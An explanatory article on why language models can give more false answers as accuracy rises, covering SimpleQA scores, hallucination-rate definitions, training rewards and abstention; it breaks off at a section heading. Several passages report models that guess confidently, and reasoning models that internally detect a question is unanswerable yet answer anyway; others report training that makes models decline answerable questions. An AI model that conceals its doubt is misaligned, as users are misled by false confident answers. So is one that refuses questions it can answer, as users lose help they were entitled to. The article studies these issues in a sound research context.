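# Why language models can give more false answers while their accuracy improves

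## How accuracy and false answers can rise together

A language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to produce new text. Most people use language models through chatbots. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) illustrates the difference with GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a product that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. When people ask chatbots factual questions, some of the answers are false. False answers often become rarer as models learn more, but a model can also give both more correct answers and more false ones than its predecessor because it declines to answer less often.

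Developers train a language model in two main stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across billions or trillions of examples and acquires a broad range of information. During post-training, developers refine the model with smaller sets of chosen examples and with rewards for good responses. This stage also affects how likely the model is to respond "I don't know." Researchers compare finished models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a standard scoring method.

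### Correct, false and declined

SimpleQA, OpenAI's benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, grades each reply as correct, false or "not attempted". *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) explains the grades with a question about which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. The answer is Wout Weghorst. A reply is correct if it names Weghorst and contains nothing that contradicts that answer. A reply that names Virgil van Dijk is false. So is one that names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk probably scored too, because a wrong statement counts as false even if the model says it is not sure. A reply is "not attempted" if the model says it does not know or tells the user to look the match up online.

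These grades give three measures, each a share of all questions, including the ones the model declined. Accuracy is the share it answered correctly, the error rate is the share it answered incorrectly, and the abstention rate is the share it declined.

The three grades are a simplification. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) calls them a "false trichotomy", since a model can also signal doubt by leaving out a detail or asking a question back. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a 6,000-question benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, adds a fourth grade for partly correct answers, such as 25 when the question calls for the exact figure of 24.8.

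Models also decline to answer for different reasons. Abstention means declining because the model does not know the answer or is unsure of it. Refusal means declining because of a rule about the topic, whether or not the model knows the answer. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) gives examples of both. A model should abstain when asked who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*, because the novel does not exist. It should refuse to write a tutorial on picking a front-door lock, even if it knows how. The paper also includes an ambiguous question, "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?", which has no single answer because more than one film has that title.

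Researchers do not agree on terms. Itai and colleagues use "abstention" for all of these cases, following the survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024). *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) uses "refusal" for declining to answer, whether for lack of knowledge or for safety. Auditors who test chatbots from the outside, such as the news-rating company NewsGuard, often cannot tell why a chatbot gave no answer, and they group all such replies as "non-response."

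Changes in the figures can come from a developer's rules as well as from how a model handles uncertainty. If a developer drops a rule against discussing elections, the model refuses less often, and its correct and false answers about elections can both rise even though it handles its own uncertainty exactly as before. SimpleQA largely avoids this problem because its questions are about things like award winners and the dates on which albums went gold, and few developers have rules about those. A "not attempted" response on SimpleQA is therefore close to abstention due to uncertainty.

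### The arithmetic

Every question ends up in exactly one of the three groups, so the shares add up to the whole:

accuracy + error rate + abstention rate = 1

Now compare two models on the same questions. The sum stays at 1, so the changes in the three shares must cancel out:

change in error rate = fall in abstention rate − rise in accuracy

The error rate therefore rises whenever abstention falls by more than accuracy rises. (A grade for partly correct answers adds a fourth term to the sum, and the reasoning stays the same.)

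In a hypothetical example, a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, answers 20 falsely and declines 30. Its successor answers 60 correctly, answers 38 falsely and declines 2. Abstentions fell by 28 and correct answers rose by 10, so false answers rose by 18. A chart of accuracy would show a clear improvement, even though the new model gives nearly twice as many false answers.

These are net changes. The successor may have failed to answer correctly some questions that its predecessor got right, so the 28 newly attempted questions did not necessarily split into exactly 10 correct and 18 false answers.

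Which model is better depends on how much harm a false answer does. Wei and colleagues describe a score that gives one point for a correct answer, nothing for a declined question and a penalty of *p* points for a false answer. The older model in the example scores 50 − 20*p* and the newer one 60 − 38*p*, so the newer model scores higher only if *p* is below 10/18, or about 0.56. If a false answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, *p* is 1 and the older model scores higher, by 30 points to 22.

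The effect also requires that the model abstained on some questions before it improved. If a model already answers everything, each additional correct answer replaces a false one, so the error rate can only fall. The SimpleQA results that Wei and colleagues published in 2024 include both situations. The models are now old, but the figures are still useful for checking the arithmetic because they cover correct answers, false answers and abstentions for several pairs of related models.

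| Pair of models (2024) | Accuracy | Abstention rate | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku → Claude 3 Opus | 5.1% → 23.5% | 75.3% → 39.6% | 19.6% → 36.9% |
| Claude 3 Opus → Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.5% → 28.9% | 39.6% → 35.0% | 36.9% → 36.1% |
| o1-mini → o1-preview | 8.1% → 42.7% | 28.5% → 9.2% | 63.4% → 48.1% |
| GPT-4o mini → GPT-4o | 8.6% → 38.2% | 0.9% → 1.0% | 90.5% → 60.8% |

Accuracy rises in all four pairs, but the error rate rises in only one, from Haiku to Opus, which were the small and large versions of the same generation of Anthropic's models. Opus's accuracy was 18.4 points higher than Haiku's, but its abstention rate was 35.7 points lower, so its error rate was 17.3 points higher. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a later model, had an abstention rate 4.6 points lower than Opus's and an accuracy 5.4 points higher, so its error rate was slightly lower. GPT-4o mini almost never abstained,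 and all of GPT-4o's gain in accuracy over it came from a lower error rate.

Among the questions each model attempted, Haiku was right 20.6% of the time and Opus 38.8%. An answer from Opus was therefore more likely to be correct, yet Opus gave nearly twice as many false answers on the same set of questions. A model's error rate can rise without its answers becoming less reliable, because the model may be attempting many more questions that are hard for it.

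### Two small OpenAI models

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers of the paper by Kalai and colleagues, gives the best-known example of the trade-off. It compares two small models on SimpleQA without web access, using figures from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety and test report released with GPT-5. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly, gave false answers to 75%, and declined 1%. Its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly, gave false answers to 26%, and declined 52%.

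The newer model is slightly less accurate than the older one but gives far fewer false answers. Comparing them in reverse order shows how accuracy and false answers can rise together. From the newer model to the older one, abstention falls by 51 points and the error rate rises by 49, while accuracy rises by only 2, so the older model answers many more questions but gives almost no more correct answers.

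Although gpt-5-thinking-mini declined about half of the questions, it was still wrong more often than right when it answered. It attempted 48% of the questions and got 26% of all questions wrong, so about 54% of its answers were false. For comparison, o4-mini attempted 99% and got 75% wrong, so about 76% of its answers were false.

The comparison is not a controlled experiment, because the two models differ in more than their readiness to abstain. The percentages are also a poor guide to everyday use, because Wei and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions for SimpleQA. They included a question only if at least one of four trial responses from OpenAI's own models was wrong. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found incorrect labels, redundant questions and an uneven spread of topics in the original, and built a cleaned set of 1,000 questions to replace it. Wei and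 colleagues had estimated that about 3% of the original questions were faulty, which could easily reverse a 2-point difference in accuracy but could not produce a 49-point difference in false answers.

The system card also contains a more direct example of accuracy and false answers rising together. The full-size gpt-5-thinking answered 55% of the SimpleQA questions correctly and 40% falsely, and declined about 5%. It was 33 points more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini, which OpenAI introduced at the same time, but its rate of false answers was also 14 points higher. Its predecessor, o3, had answered 54% correctly and 46% falsely, so gpt-5-thinking improved on o3 in both respects. Whether gpt-5-thinking shows the effect therefore depends on which model it is compared with.

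### What "hallucination rate" measures

Researchers often call false answers "hallucinations", but "hallucination rate" has no settled meaning because different reports divide the number of false answers by different totals. OpenAI's system card divides by all the questions in SimpleQA, so its hallucination rate is the error rate. Jackson and colleagues divide by only the questions that the model did not answer correctly, which include false, partly correct and declined answers. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version of the benchmark, keeps that definition. A reader might also care about the share of attempted answers that are false. The same models can rank differently on these three measures.

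| Correct / false / declined | False, of all questions | False, of attempted questions | False, of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 20 / 30 (invented) | 20% | 29% | 40% |
| 20 / 20 / 60 (invented) | 20% | 50% | 25% |
| 60 / 38 / 2 (invented) | 38% | 39% | 95% |
| 24 / 75 / 1 (o4-mini) | 75% | 76% | 99% |
| 22 / 26 / 52 (gpt-5-thinking-mini) | 26% | 54% | 33% |

The first two rows contain the same number of false answers. The model with 50 correct answers has the worse hallucination rate under the AA-Omniscience definition, 40% against 25%, because its false answers are divided by a smaller number of questions not answered correctly. The same model is clearly better when false answers are measured as a share of attempts.

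AA-Omniscience divides false answers by only the cases where a model does not have the right answer, because in those cases it can still either give a false answer or say that it does not know. The resulting hallucination rate measures the model's tendency to guess, separately from how much it knows. A low error rate might come from caution or just from knowing a lot, and the hallucination rate helps to tell which.

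The hallucination rate can go up while the number of false answers goes down. If a model improves from 50 correct, 20 false and 30 declined to 80 correct, 15 false and 5 declined, it gives fewer false answers, but its hallucination rate rises from 40% (20 of the 50 questions it didn't answer correctly) to 75% (15 of 20). A low rate doesn't imply much knowledge either, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. On the current version of the benchmark, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy (79%) and Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate (4%).

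For longer answers, researchers often count individual claims instead of questions, which changes the rates. The system card gives gpt-5-thinking a hallucination rate of 40% on SimpleQA without web access. On three sets of prompts that call for long factual answers, also without web access, OpenAI found that 1.1%, 1.4% and 3.7% of the model's claims were false. The gap is partly because SimpleQA is deliberately difficult. It is probably also because a model writing a biography can leave out a date it does not know, whereas a SimpleQA question may ask for that date. If a headline compares a 40% rate for one model with a 4% rate for another, the difference may only reflect whether questions or claims were counted.

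### Knowing and answering

A model can abstain sensibly only if it has some indication of which answers are likely to be wrong. Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a weather forecaster, who is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days forecast to have a 30% chance of rain. Wei and colleagues measured calibration in two ways. They asked models to state a percentage of confidence with each answer, and they also asked a model the same question 100 times and counted how often its most frequent answer appeared. On both measures, more confident answers were more often correct, and larger models were better calibrated than smaller models from the same family. But when the 2024 models stated their confidence, they consistently overstated it.

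Good calibration alone does not prevent false answers. A perfectly calibrated model might be 90% confident on each of 50 questions and 20% confident on each of another 50. If it answers only when it is more likely right than wrong, it will give about 45 correct answers and 5 false ones, and decline the other 50 questions. If it answers everything, it will give about 55 correct answers and 45 false ones. Accuracy rises from 45% to 55% and false answers increase ninefold, although the model's knowledge and calibration are the same in both cases and only the confidence threshold for answering differs. Accuracy figures don't show whether a gain came from new knowledge or a lower threshold, so the abstention rate has to be reported with them.

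Three causes affect how many false answers a model gives. The first is pressure to answer every query. Kalai and colleagues trace this to benchmarks that give "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer, so a guess can only help the score. The second is outdated knowledge. Every model has a knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. For GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, the software developer Simon Willison gives that date as September 30, 2024. The third is the wording of the question, especially when it contains a false premise, such as the assumption that an event took place when it did not. Pressure to answer affects the number of false answers by changing how often the model declines to answer. Outdated knowledge and wording can turn a correct answer into a false one even if the model declines as often as before.

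## Why training teaches models to guess

Both stages of training contribute to guessing. After pretraining, a model produces some false statements even if all its training text is true. Post-training could teach the model to abstain when it would be wrong, but the most common scoring methods give a guess a higher expected score than "I don't know."

### Why pretraining produces false statements

A base model is a language model that has been pretrained but not post-trained. It assigns a probability to every possible next word, and therefore to every complete statement, and generates text by drawing from those probabilities. Large base models rarely misspell words, but they often get obscure birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues attribute this difference to patterns in the data. Spelling follows rules that a model can learn from examples, while a person's name gives no clue to their birthday.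 In their analogy, a program can learn to distinguish photos of cats from photos of dogs, but it could never learn to determine a pet's birthday from its photo.

*Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026) sets out the formal argument in notes on an MIT lecture by Adam Kalai, the first author of the OpenAI paper. It links generating true statements to a simpler task, judging whether a given statement is true. A model that does badly at the simpler task must also do badly at the harder one. Computer scientists call this kind of link a reduction.

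Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of erroneous ones. For birthdays, E is much larger than V, because each person has 1 correct date and 364 wrong ones (ignoring leap years). The argument is based on the assumption that the training text contains only valid statements. Real training text contains mistakes, but this assumption makes it possible to show that a model would produce false statements even without them.

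The judging task works like a coin flip. On heads, the examiner draws a valid statement, with the same frequencies as in the training text. On tails, the examiner picks one of the erroneous statements at random. The base model can serve as the judge through a simple rule: call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of erroneous statements, and otherwise call it invalid. The bound is then

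hallucination error ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

- The hallucination error is the probability that a statement generated by the base model is false.
- The misclassification rate is the share of statements in the coin-flip task that the judge gets wrong.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of erroneous ones, which is usually small.
- δ (delta) measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements the judge accepts and the share of the training text that those statements make up.

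The bound holds because both kinds of mistake the judge can make are tied to false output from the model. If the judge accepts a false statement, the model gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, so it will sometimes generate it. Suppose instead that the judge rejects valid statements that make up 30% of the training text. Unless δ is large, the model also puts about 30% of its probability on statements that the judge rejects. Little of that can go to valid statements, because each rejected one has a probability of at most 1/|E|, for a total of at most |V|/|E|. The rest must go to false statements. The factor of 2 appears because valid and erroneous statements each make up half of the judging task.

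Suppose a model has learned the names of a group of people but none of their birthdays, so it spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates for each person. The judge then rejects every statement, because each one's probability falls just below the cutoff. It is wrong about the valid statements, which make up half of the task, so the first term is 2 × 0.5 = 1. |V|/|E| is 1/364 and δ is zero, so by the bound at least 363 out of 364 generated birthdays, or 99.7%, will be false. The true figure is 364 out of 365, which is also 99.7%.

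Pretraining tends to make δ small. It works by lowering a measure called the loss, which falls when the model gives more probability to the text that actually appears. If the accepted statements make up 70% of the training text but the model gives them only 60% of its probability, scaling up the probabilities of those statements would lower the loss. Horokh and Rizzo show that the loss changes at a rate equal to δ under this kind of rescaling, so δ must be zero wherever the loss is at a minimum. Having δ equal zero is a much weaker condition than calibration on individual questions, because δ compares only two totals.

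### Facts that appear once

The misclassification rate is hard to measure for a real model, but Horokh and Rizzo also give a version of the bound that uses the singleton rate, which only requires counting. The singleton rate is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training sample, divided by the number of statements in the sample. If each question has exactly one correct answer besides "I don't know," then with at least 99% probability the hallucination error is no lower than the singleton rate minus a small term.

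Suppose the training text contains 10,000 statements of people's birthdays. Most are about celebrities and repeat one another, but 2,000 give a birthday that is stated nowhere else in the text. These make up 20% of the statements, which is the singleton rate, so a base model trained on this text will get at least about 20% of the birthdays it generates wrong.

Counting singletons estimates how often new text will contain a birthday the model has never seen. If you remove one of the 10,000 statements at random, there is a 20% chance that the person's birthday appears nowhere in the remaining text, so about 20% of the statements in similar new text will give a birthday the model has never seen. A model that matches the overall frequencies of the text has to give about the same share of its probability to unseen birthdays, and nearly all of those guesses will be wrong because it can't tell the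 right date from the other 364.

Kalai and Vempala (2024) had already proved a lower bound on hallucination for base models that predict text well. The newer argument links hallucination to judging validity, which explains why some errors disappear as models get larger and others don't. A large enough model can learn to judge spelling, so the bound doesn't rule out almost perfect spelling.

The bound constrains finished chatbots much less. Suppose a model answers "I don't know" to everything, and this phrase makes up 1% of the training text. The model never says anything false. Used as a classifier, it accepts only "I don't know" and rejects the other 99% of valid text, so twice its misclassification rate is 0.99. But δ is also 0.99, because the model gives all of its probability to a phrase that makes up only 1% of the training text. The two terms cancel, and the bound allows a hallucination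 error of zero. Pretraining would never produce such a model, because the model predicts text very badly. Post-training has no such restriction. Because a model can abstain, Kalai and colleagues reject the idea that hallucinations are inevitable.

The bound also doesn't explain why a model would give more false answers than its predecessor. If a larger training text repeats more of the birthdays, the singleton rate falls and so does the minimum error. Pretraining accounts for the gaps in a model's knowledge, but whether the model fills them with guesses depends on what happens afterwards.

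### When guessing pays

Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If a model has a probability *c* of being right, its expected score is *c* for answering and 0 for abstaining, so answering is better whenever *c* is above zero. Kalai and colleagues use the example of an unknown birthday, where a random date has a 1-in-365 chance of being right and "I don't know" always scores 0. Over 3,650 unknown birthdays, a model that always guesses will gain about 10 points and give about 3,640 false answers, but a leaderboard based on accuracy will show only the points.

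A penalty for false answers changes the result. Choose a threshold *t* and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each false answer, with 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for abstaining. The expected score for answering is then

*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*c* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only if *c* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.5, the penalty is 1 point, and answering raises the expected score if the model is more likely to be right than wrong. With *t* = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points, and answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% confident.

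| Confidence | Expected score, no penalty | Expected score, *t* = 0.5 (penalty 1) | Expected score, *t* = 0.9 (penalty 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −6.0 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −3.0 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | −1.0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.5 |

The formula also gives the break-even penalty for the two hypothetical models described earlier. The newer model made 28 more attempts and gained 10 correct answers from them, or about 36%. A threshold of 36% corresponds to a penalty of 0.36/0.64, or about 0.56.

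Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, traces the rule to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on when a recognition system should decline to classify something. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses an equivalent version, with 1 − *t* points for a correct answer and −*t* for a false one. The paper points out that the rule's main limitation is that it gives a model a reason to abstain but no information about how likely its answer is to be right.

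Ravikumar found that none of four well-known benchmarks, all from 2021 or earlier, gives any credit for abstaining. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question, a random guess earns 0.25 points on average. Ravikumar also rescored the 2024 SimpleQA results with penalties for wrong answers. GPT-4o came second of eight models on accuracy but sixth with a 1-point penalty, behind Claude 3 Haiku, which had attempted only a quarter of the questions. With that penalty, a model that always abstained would have beaten all eight, because none of them was right on even half of its attempts. A penalized score can therefore rank a useless model first, and Ravikumar recommends publishing abstention rates along with rankings for a range of penalties.

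Scoring by accuracy can also make an improvement look like a decline. Horokh and Rizzo describe an experiment in which Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each answered every SimpleQA question twice. The first answer was kept if the two agreed and replaced with "I don't know" if they didn't. The models gave fewer false answers, but their accuracy also fell because some of the discarded answers had been correct. A developer choosing on accuracy alone would have kept the version without this check, which gave more false answers.

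Scoring a model on a test does not by itself change how it behaves. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) found that leading models almost never abstain, even when the prompt states the penalty for a wrong answer. The tendency to guess has to come from training, and the evidence points to learning from human preferences and learning to reason, both parts of post-training.

### The preference for confident answers

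In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a separate program that predicts which responses people will prefer. They then adjust the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. If people or reward models mark down expressions of doubt, the language model will learn to avoid them.

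*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that both a reward model and the human annotators in the preference data marked down hedging. The reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with added certainty ("I'm sure that...") 0.82, and statements with added doubt −1.86. The annotators also preferred plain statements to emphatic ones, but only slightly. Models trained on human feedback used more expressions of certainty than of doubt, while base models and models trained only to follow instructions did the reverse.

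Reward models respond differently to numerical confidence scores than to confidence expressed in words. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) attached different confidence scores to identical responses, and the reward models consistently gave higher rewards to the versions with higher confidence scores, whether the response was good or bad.

More recent reward models have the same weakness. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the one that led the main reward-model leaderboard. The researchers added an opening such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some correct and incorrect answers to questions on math, general knowledge and other subjects. A good reward model should score a hedged wrong answer above a confident wrong one, because the hedge warns the user. All five scored the confident one higher. When the correct answer was hedged,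 the reward models' accuracy at scoring it above an incorrect answer fell by an average of 22.6%.

Fein and colleagues reduced the bias without retraining by removing a direction in the reward model's internal activity that separated hedged from direct answers. The corrected reward models preferred direct answers when they could identify the right answer and hedged answers when they could not. The bias is therefore at least partly a superficial reaction to certain phrases.

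These experiments measure hedging, which differs from abstention because a hedged answer still counts as false if it is wrong. Penalizing doubt probably also discourages models from declining to answer, since "I don't know" expresses more doubt than any hedge. The studies show a bias in the reward signal but do not measure how many more false answers it causes.

### Reasoning training and AbstentionBench

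Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the final answer against a known solution. The reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. This is the same as accuracy scoring, except that training uses the score to change the model directly.

GRPO, a widely used training method, samples a group of responses to the same question and compares each response's reward with the group's average. Responses above the average become more likely, and those below it become less likely. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, and a group of eight contains one lucky guess, five wrong answers and two responses of "I don't know." The average reward is 1/8, so the lucky guess becomes more likely, while "I don't know" becomes less likely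 along with the wrong answers. If all eight responses are wrong or abstain, they all score 0 and the group has no effect on training. "I don't know" therefore never scores above the average, and it becomes less likely whenever a guess in the same group is correct.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measured how often 20 models abstained when they should, using more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. The questions on which a model should abstain include ones with no known answer, ones with false premises, and ones that leave out essential information. For example, one question asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but does not give the dog's weight. Kirichenko and colleagues counted any reply that avoided a definite answer as an abstention, including a request for the missing detail. Another language model graded the replies and agreed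 with human labels 88% of the time.

Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) were nearly equally good at abstaining on average. To measure the effect of reasoning training, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from: DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning models were 24% worse at abstaining on average. They were worse even on math and science questions, the subjects in which they had improved most. Allowing s1.1 to reason for longer raised its accuracy, but its abstention either stayed the same or got worse. The chains of reasoning often included doubts that the final answers left out.

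The 24% figure comes from only two pairs of models, though it is often quoted as an effect of reasoning training in general. The reasoning model in each pair learned by imitating worked solutions that another model had written, not through reinforcement learning, so the comparison cannot show that rewarding correct answers caused the drop.

The same paper comes closer to showing that with Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published a version from each stage of post-training. On most kinds of question, abstention improved when the model learned from example responses and again when it learned from preferences, then got worse after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The preference stage therefore did not reduce abstention in this case, despite the bias of reward models against doubt. On questions that lacked essential context, however, abstention had already dropped sharply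 when the model learned from example responses.

Newer models show the same pattern. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and ordinary versions from six model families, using a prompt that warned that information might be missing. The ordinary models did better on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, mainly because of four of the six pairs. The reasoning models did worse on unanswerable questions, and also worse than human participants. They usually identified the missing information within about the first quarter of their reasoning, but continued reasoning and answered anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models detect internally that a problem cannot be solved but fail to say so.

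Tsvilodub and colleagues then trained several small reasoning models with a different reward, which penalized any reasoning after the model had worked out whether something was missing. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average, and the reasoning became 44% shorter. Long reasoning and good abstention are therefore compatible if the reward encourages both.

### Changing only the reward

The clearest evidence about rewards comes from experiments that compare the same model before and after training. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four small open models on about 40,000 competition math problems. With every problem, they instructed the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer, but they gave a reward of 1 only for the correct solution. They then tested the models on unanswerable questions: math problems with missing or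 contradictory information, and factual questions such as where all aliens live.

All four models abstained less after training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate on one set of unanswerable math problems fell from 30% to 8%. Shi and colleagues repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable versions, and rewarded only "I don't know" on those.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, standard → with unanswerable problems | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, standard → with unanswerable problems |
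|---|---|---|
| Abstention, unanswerable math (UMWP) | 8% → 85% | 0% → 79% |
| Abstention, unanswerable facts (SelfAware) | 9% → 99% | 1% → 70% |
| Accuracy, grade-school math (GSM8K) | 90% → 85% | 83% → 79% |
| Accuracy, competition math (AMC23) | 57% → 50% | 15% → 12% |

The loss of accuracy was modest, and training on math alone made the models abstain on factual questions as well. But all five accuracy tests were in math. A model that answered "I don't know" to every factual question would also score 99% on the unanswerable ones, so the results do not show that the models had learned to distinguish answerable factual questions from unanswerable ones. The method also failed on the smallest model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which reached only 4% on the unanswerable math problems and needed a much larger share of them in its training.

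Questions that have an answer, but one the model might not know, are closer to everyday use. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two of the same models on factual questions that people had typed into Google, using several different rewards. In the table, "before" means the original model, prompted to abstain if unsure.

| Model and reward | Accuracy | Abstention rate | Error rate |
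|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 1 for correct, 0 otherwise | 37.0% | 0.0% | 63.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with −1 for false answers | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 1 for correct, 0 otherwise | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with −1 for false answers | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |

When trained with a reward only for correct answers, Qwen became more accurate but also gave more false answers. Its abstention rate fell by 32.5 percentage points and its accuracy rose by 14, so its error rate rose by 18.5. Llama stopped abstaining altogether under the same reward, yet it gave fewer false answers. It had abstained on only 6% of the questions before this training, and its accuracy rose by 17.6 points, so its error rate fell by 11.6. Gao and colleagues saw the same contrast on two other sets of questions,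 one on general knowledge and one on biomedicine.

This contrast may help explain why researchers disagree about whether reasoning training increases false answers. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one study in which reinforcement learning reduced hallucination if it followed training on example solutions, and another in which it often increased hallucination even after such training. If the models in these studies decline to answer at different rates before training, the same training can move their error rates in opposite directions.

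### Why a penalty is not a complete solution

Deducting points for false answers during training, the remedy the scoring formula suggests, can make a model abstain too often. The table shows that with a penalty of 1 point, Qwen abstained on 83% of the questions and lost about half of its accuracy. Gao and colleagues trace this to the early part of training, when many groups of responses contain only wrong answers and abstentions. In those groups abstaining always scores above the average, so the model learns to abstain before it has learned to find the correct answers. In one configuration Llama ended up abstaining on every question. Learning then stops because all responses in a group earn the same reward.

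The method proposed by Gao and colleagues rewards "I don't know" only if none of the sampled responses to a question is correct, and penalizes it otherwise. It also begins by using the simple reward for correct answers on half of the training questions. Llama trained this way had an accuracy of 42.7% and an error rate of 16.7%, both better than before training. Qwen also improved on both measures.

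Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain such collapses mathematically in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. They prove that, under certain conditions, a model trained with the penalty will drift toward abstaining on everything, including questions it could answer well enough to gain points. One condition is that answering every question would lose points on average. Another is that the model's decisions to abstain on different questions depend on shared internal features, so learning to abstain on hard questions also makes it more likely to abstain on easy ones. Training usually includes a term that pulls the model back toward its original behavior, but this pull weakens at the same rate as the reward signal. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from below zero toward zero, so the model appears to be improving. In a test, a 1.5-billion-parameter model stopped answering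 questions it could still solve within the first ten training steps.

Che and colleagues also found that the standard version of GRPO can override the chosen penalty. That version divides each reward by the spread of rewards in its group. Once the model answers so rarely that few groups contain more than one answer, this division makes every penalty act like a penalty of 1 point. A developer who sets the penalty at 4.5 points, so that the model should answer only above 82% confidence, could end up with a threshold of 50%. Che and colleagues recommend training the model to answer every question and report its confidence honestly, and applying the threshold only when people use the model.

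Training does not always end in collapse, though. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a small model on grade-school math with a fixed reward for "I don't know" and a larger one for a correct answer. The model began with an accuracy of about 70%, so the scoring formula predicts that it should keep answering as long as "I don't know" earns less than 70% of what a correct answer does. No run below the threshold ended in collapse, on these problems or in the other settings they studied. When the reward for "I don't know" was high enough, the model almost stopped answering. The formula can thus predict what a model will learn on average, but a developer who sets the reward wrongly gets a model that answers nearly everything or nearly nothing.

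### Do benchmarks train models?

Kalai and colleagues put much of the blame on leaderboards, though they acknowledge in their post that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations." They argue that leaderboards influence models through developers, who compete on accuracy and so have a reason to prefer models that guess. In their view, adding a few tests that reward abstention would not help much as long as hundreds of others reward guessing.

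Ravikumar makes the argument more precise by separating the reward used in training, the scores developers use to choose which model to release, and companies' decisions about how a product should behave. Benchmarks mainly affect the choice of which model to release. They affect training directly only if developers also train on them, as with GSM8K. Ravikumar cites an experiment by Yin and colleagues in which reinforcement learning on GSM8K's math problems made models more likely to call software tools that were not available, even though the training involved no tools.

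The main evidence against blaming benchmarks is that developers have reduced false answers without waiting for benchmarks to change. Ravikumar acknowledges that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all improved abstention through post-training aimed at honesty. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it was slightly less accurate on SimpleQA than o4-mini. Ravikumar replies that such training helps only where a model can detect its own uncertainty, and that other errors will remain until benchmarks reward abstention. Ravikumar presents this as a conjecture, and would no longer consider benchmark reform a prerequisite if post-training alone brought errors below 10% on a benchmark of questions that no system could answer.

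The evidence that training rewards encourage guessing is much stronger than the evidence that leaderboards do. Gao et al. and Shi et al. changed the reward or the training problems, and this changed how often the models abstained. They worked with small open models, however, and the largest companies do not publish their rewards in enough detail to show how far the results carry over. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on leaderboards, which would require observing how developers choose between a more accurate model and a more cautious one. Benchmark scores probably influence those choices, but a developer that wants fewer false answers can change the training reward without waiting for leaderboards to change.

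## How a model decides whether to answer, and whether that can be improved

Training rewards change how often a model abstains. To study how the model decides whether to answer, interpretability researchers record its internal activity and alter parts of it to see how the output changes. They have found that a model can answer a question even when its internal activity contains signs that it is unable to. Prompts, further training and separate checks can all make models abstain more often, but getting them to abstain on the right questions is much harder.

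### Familiar names

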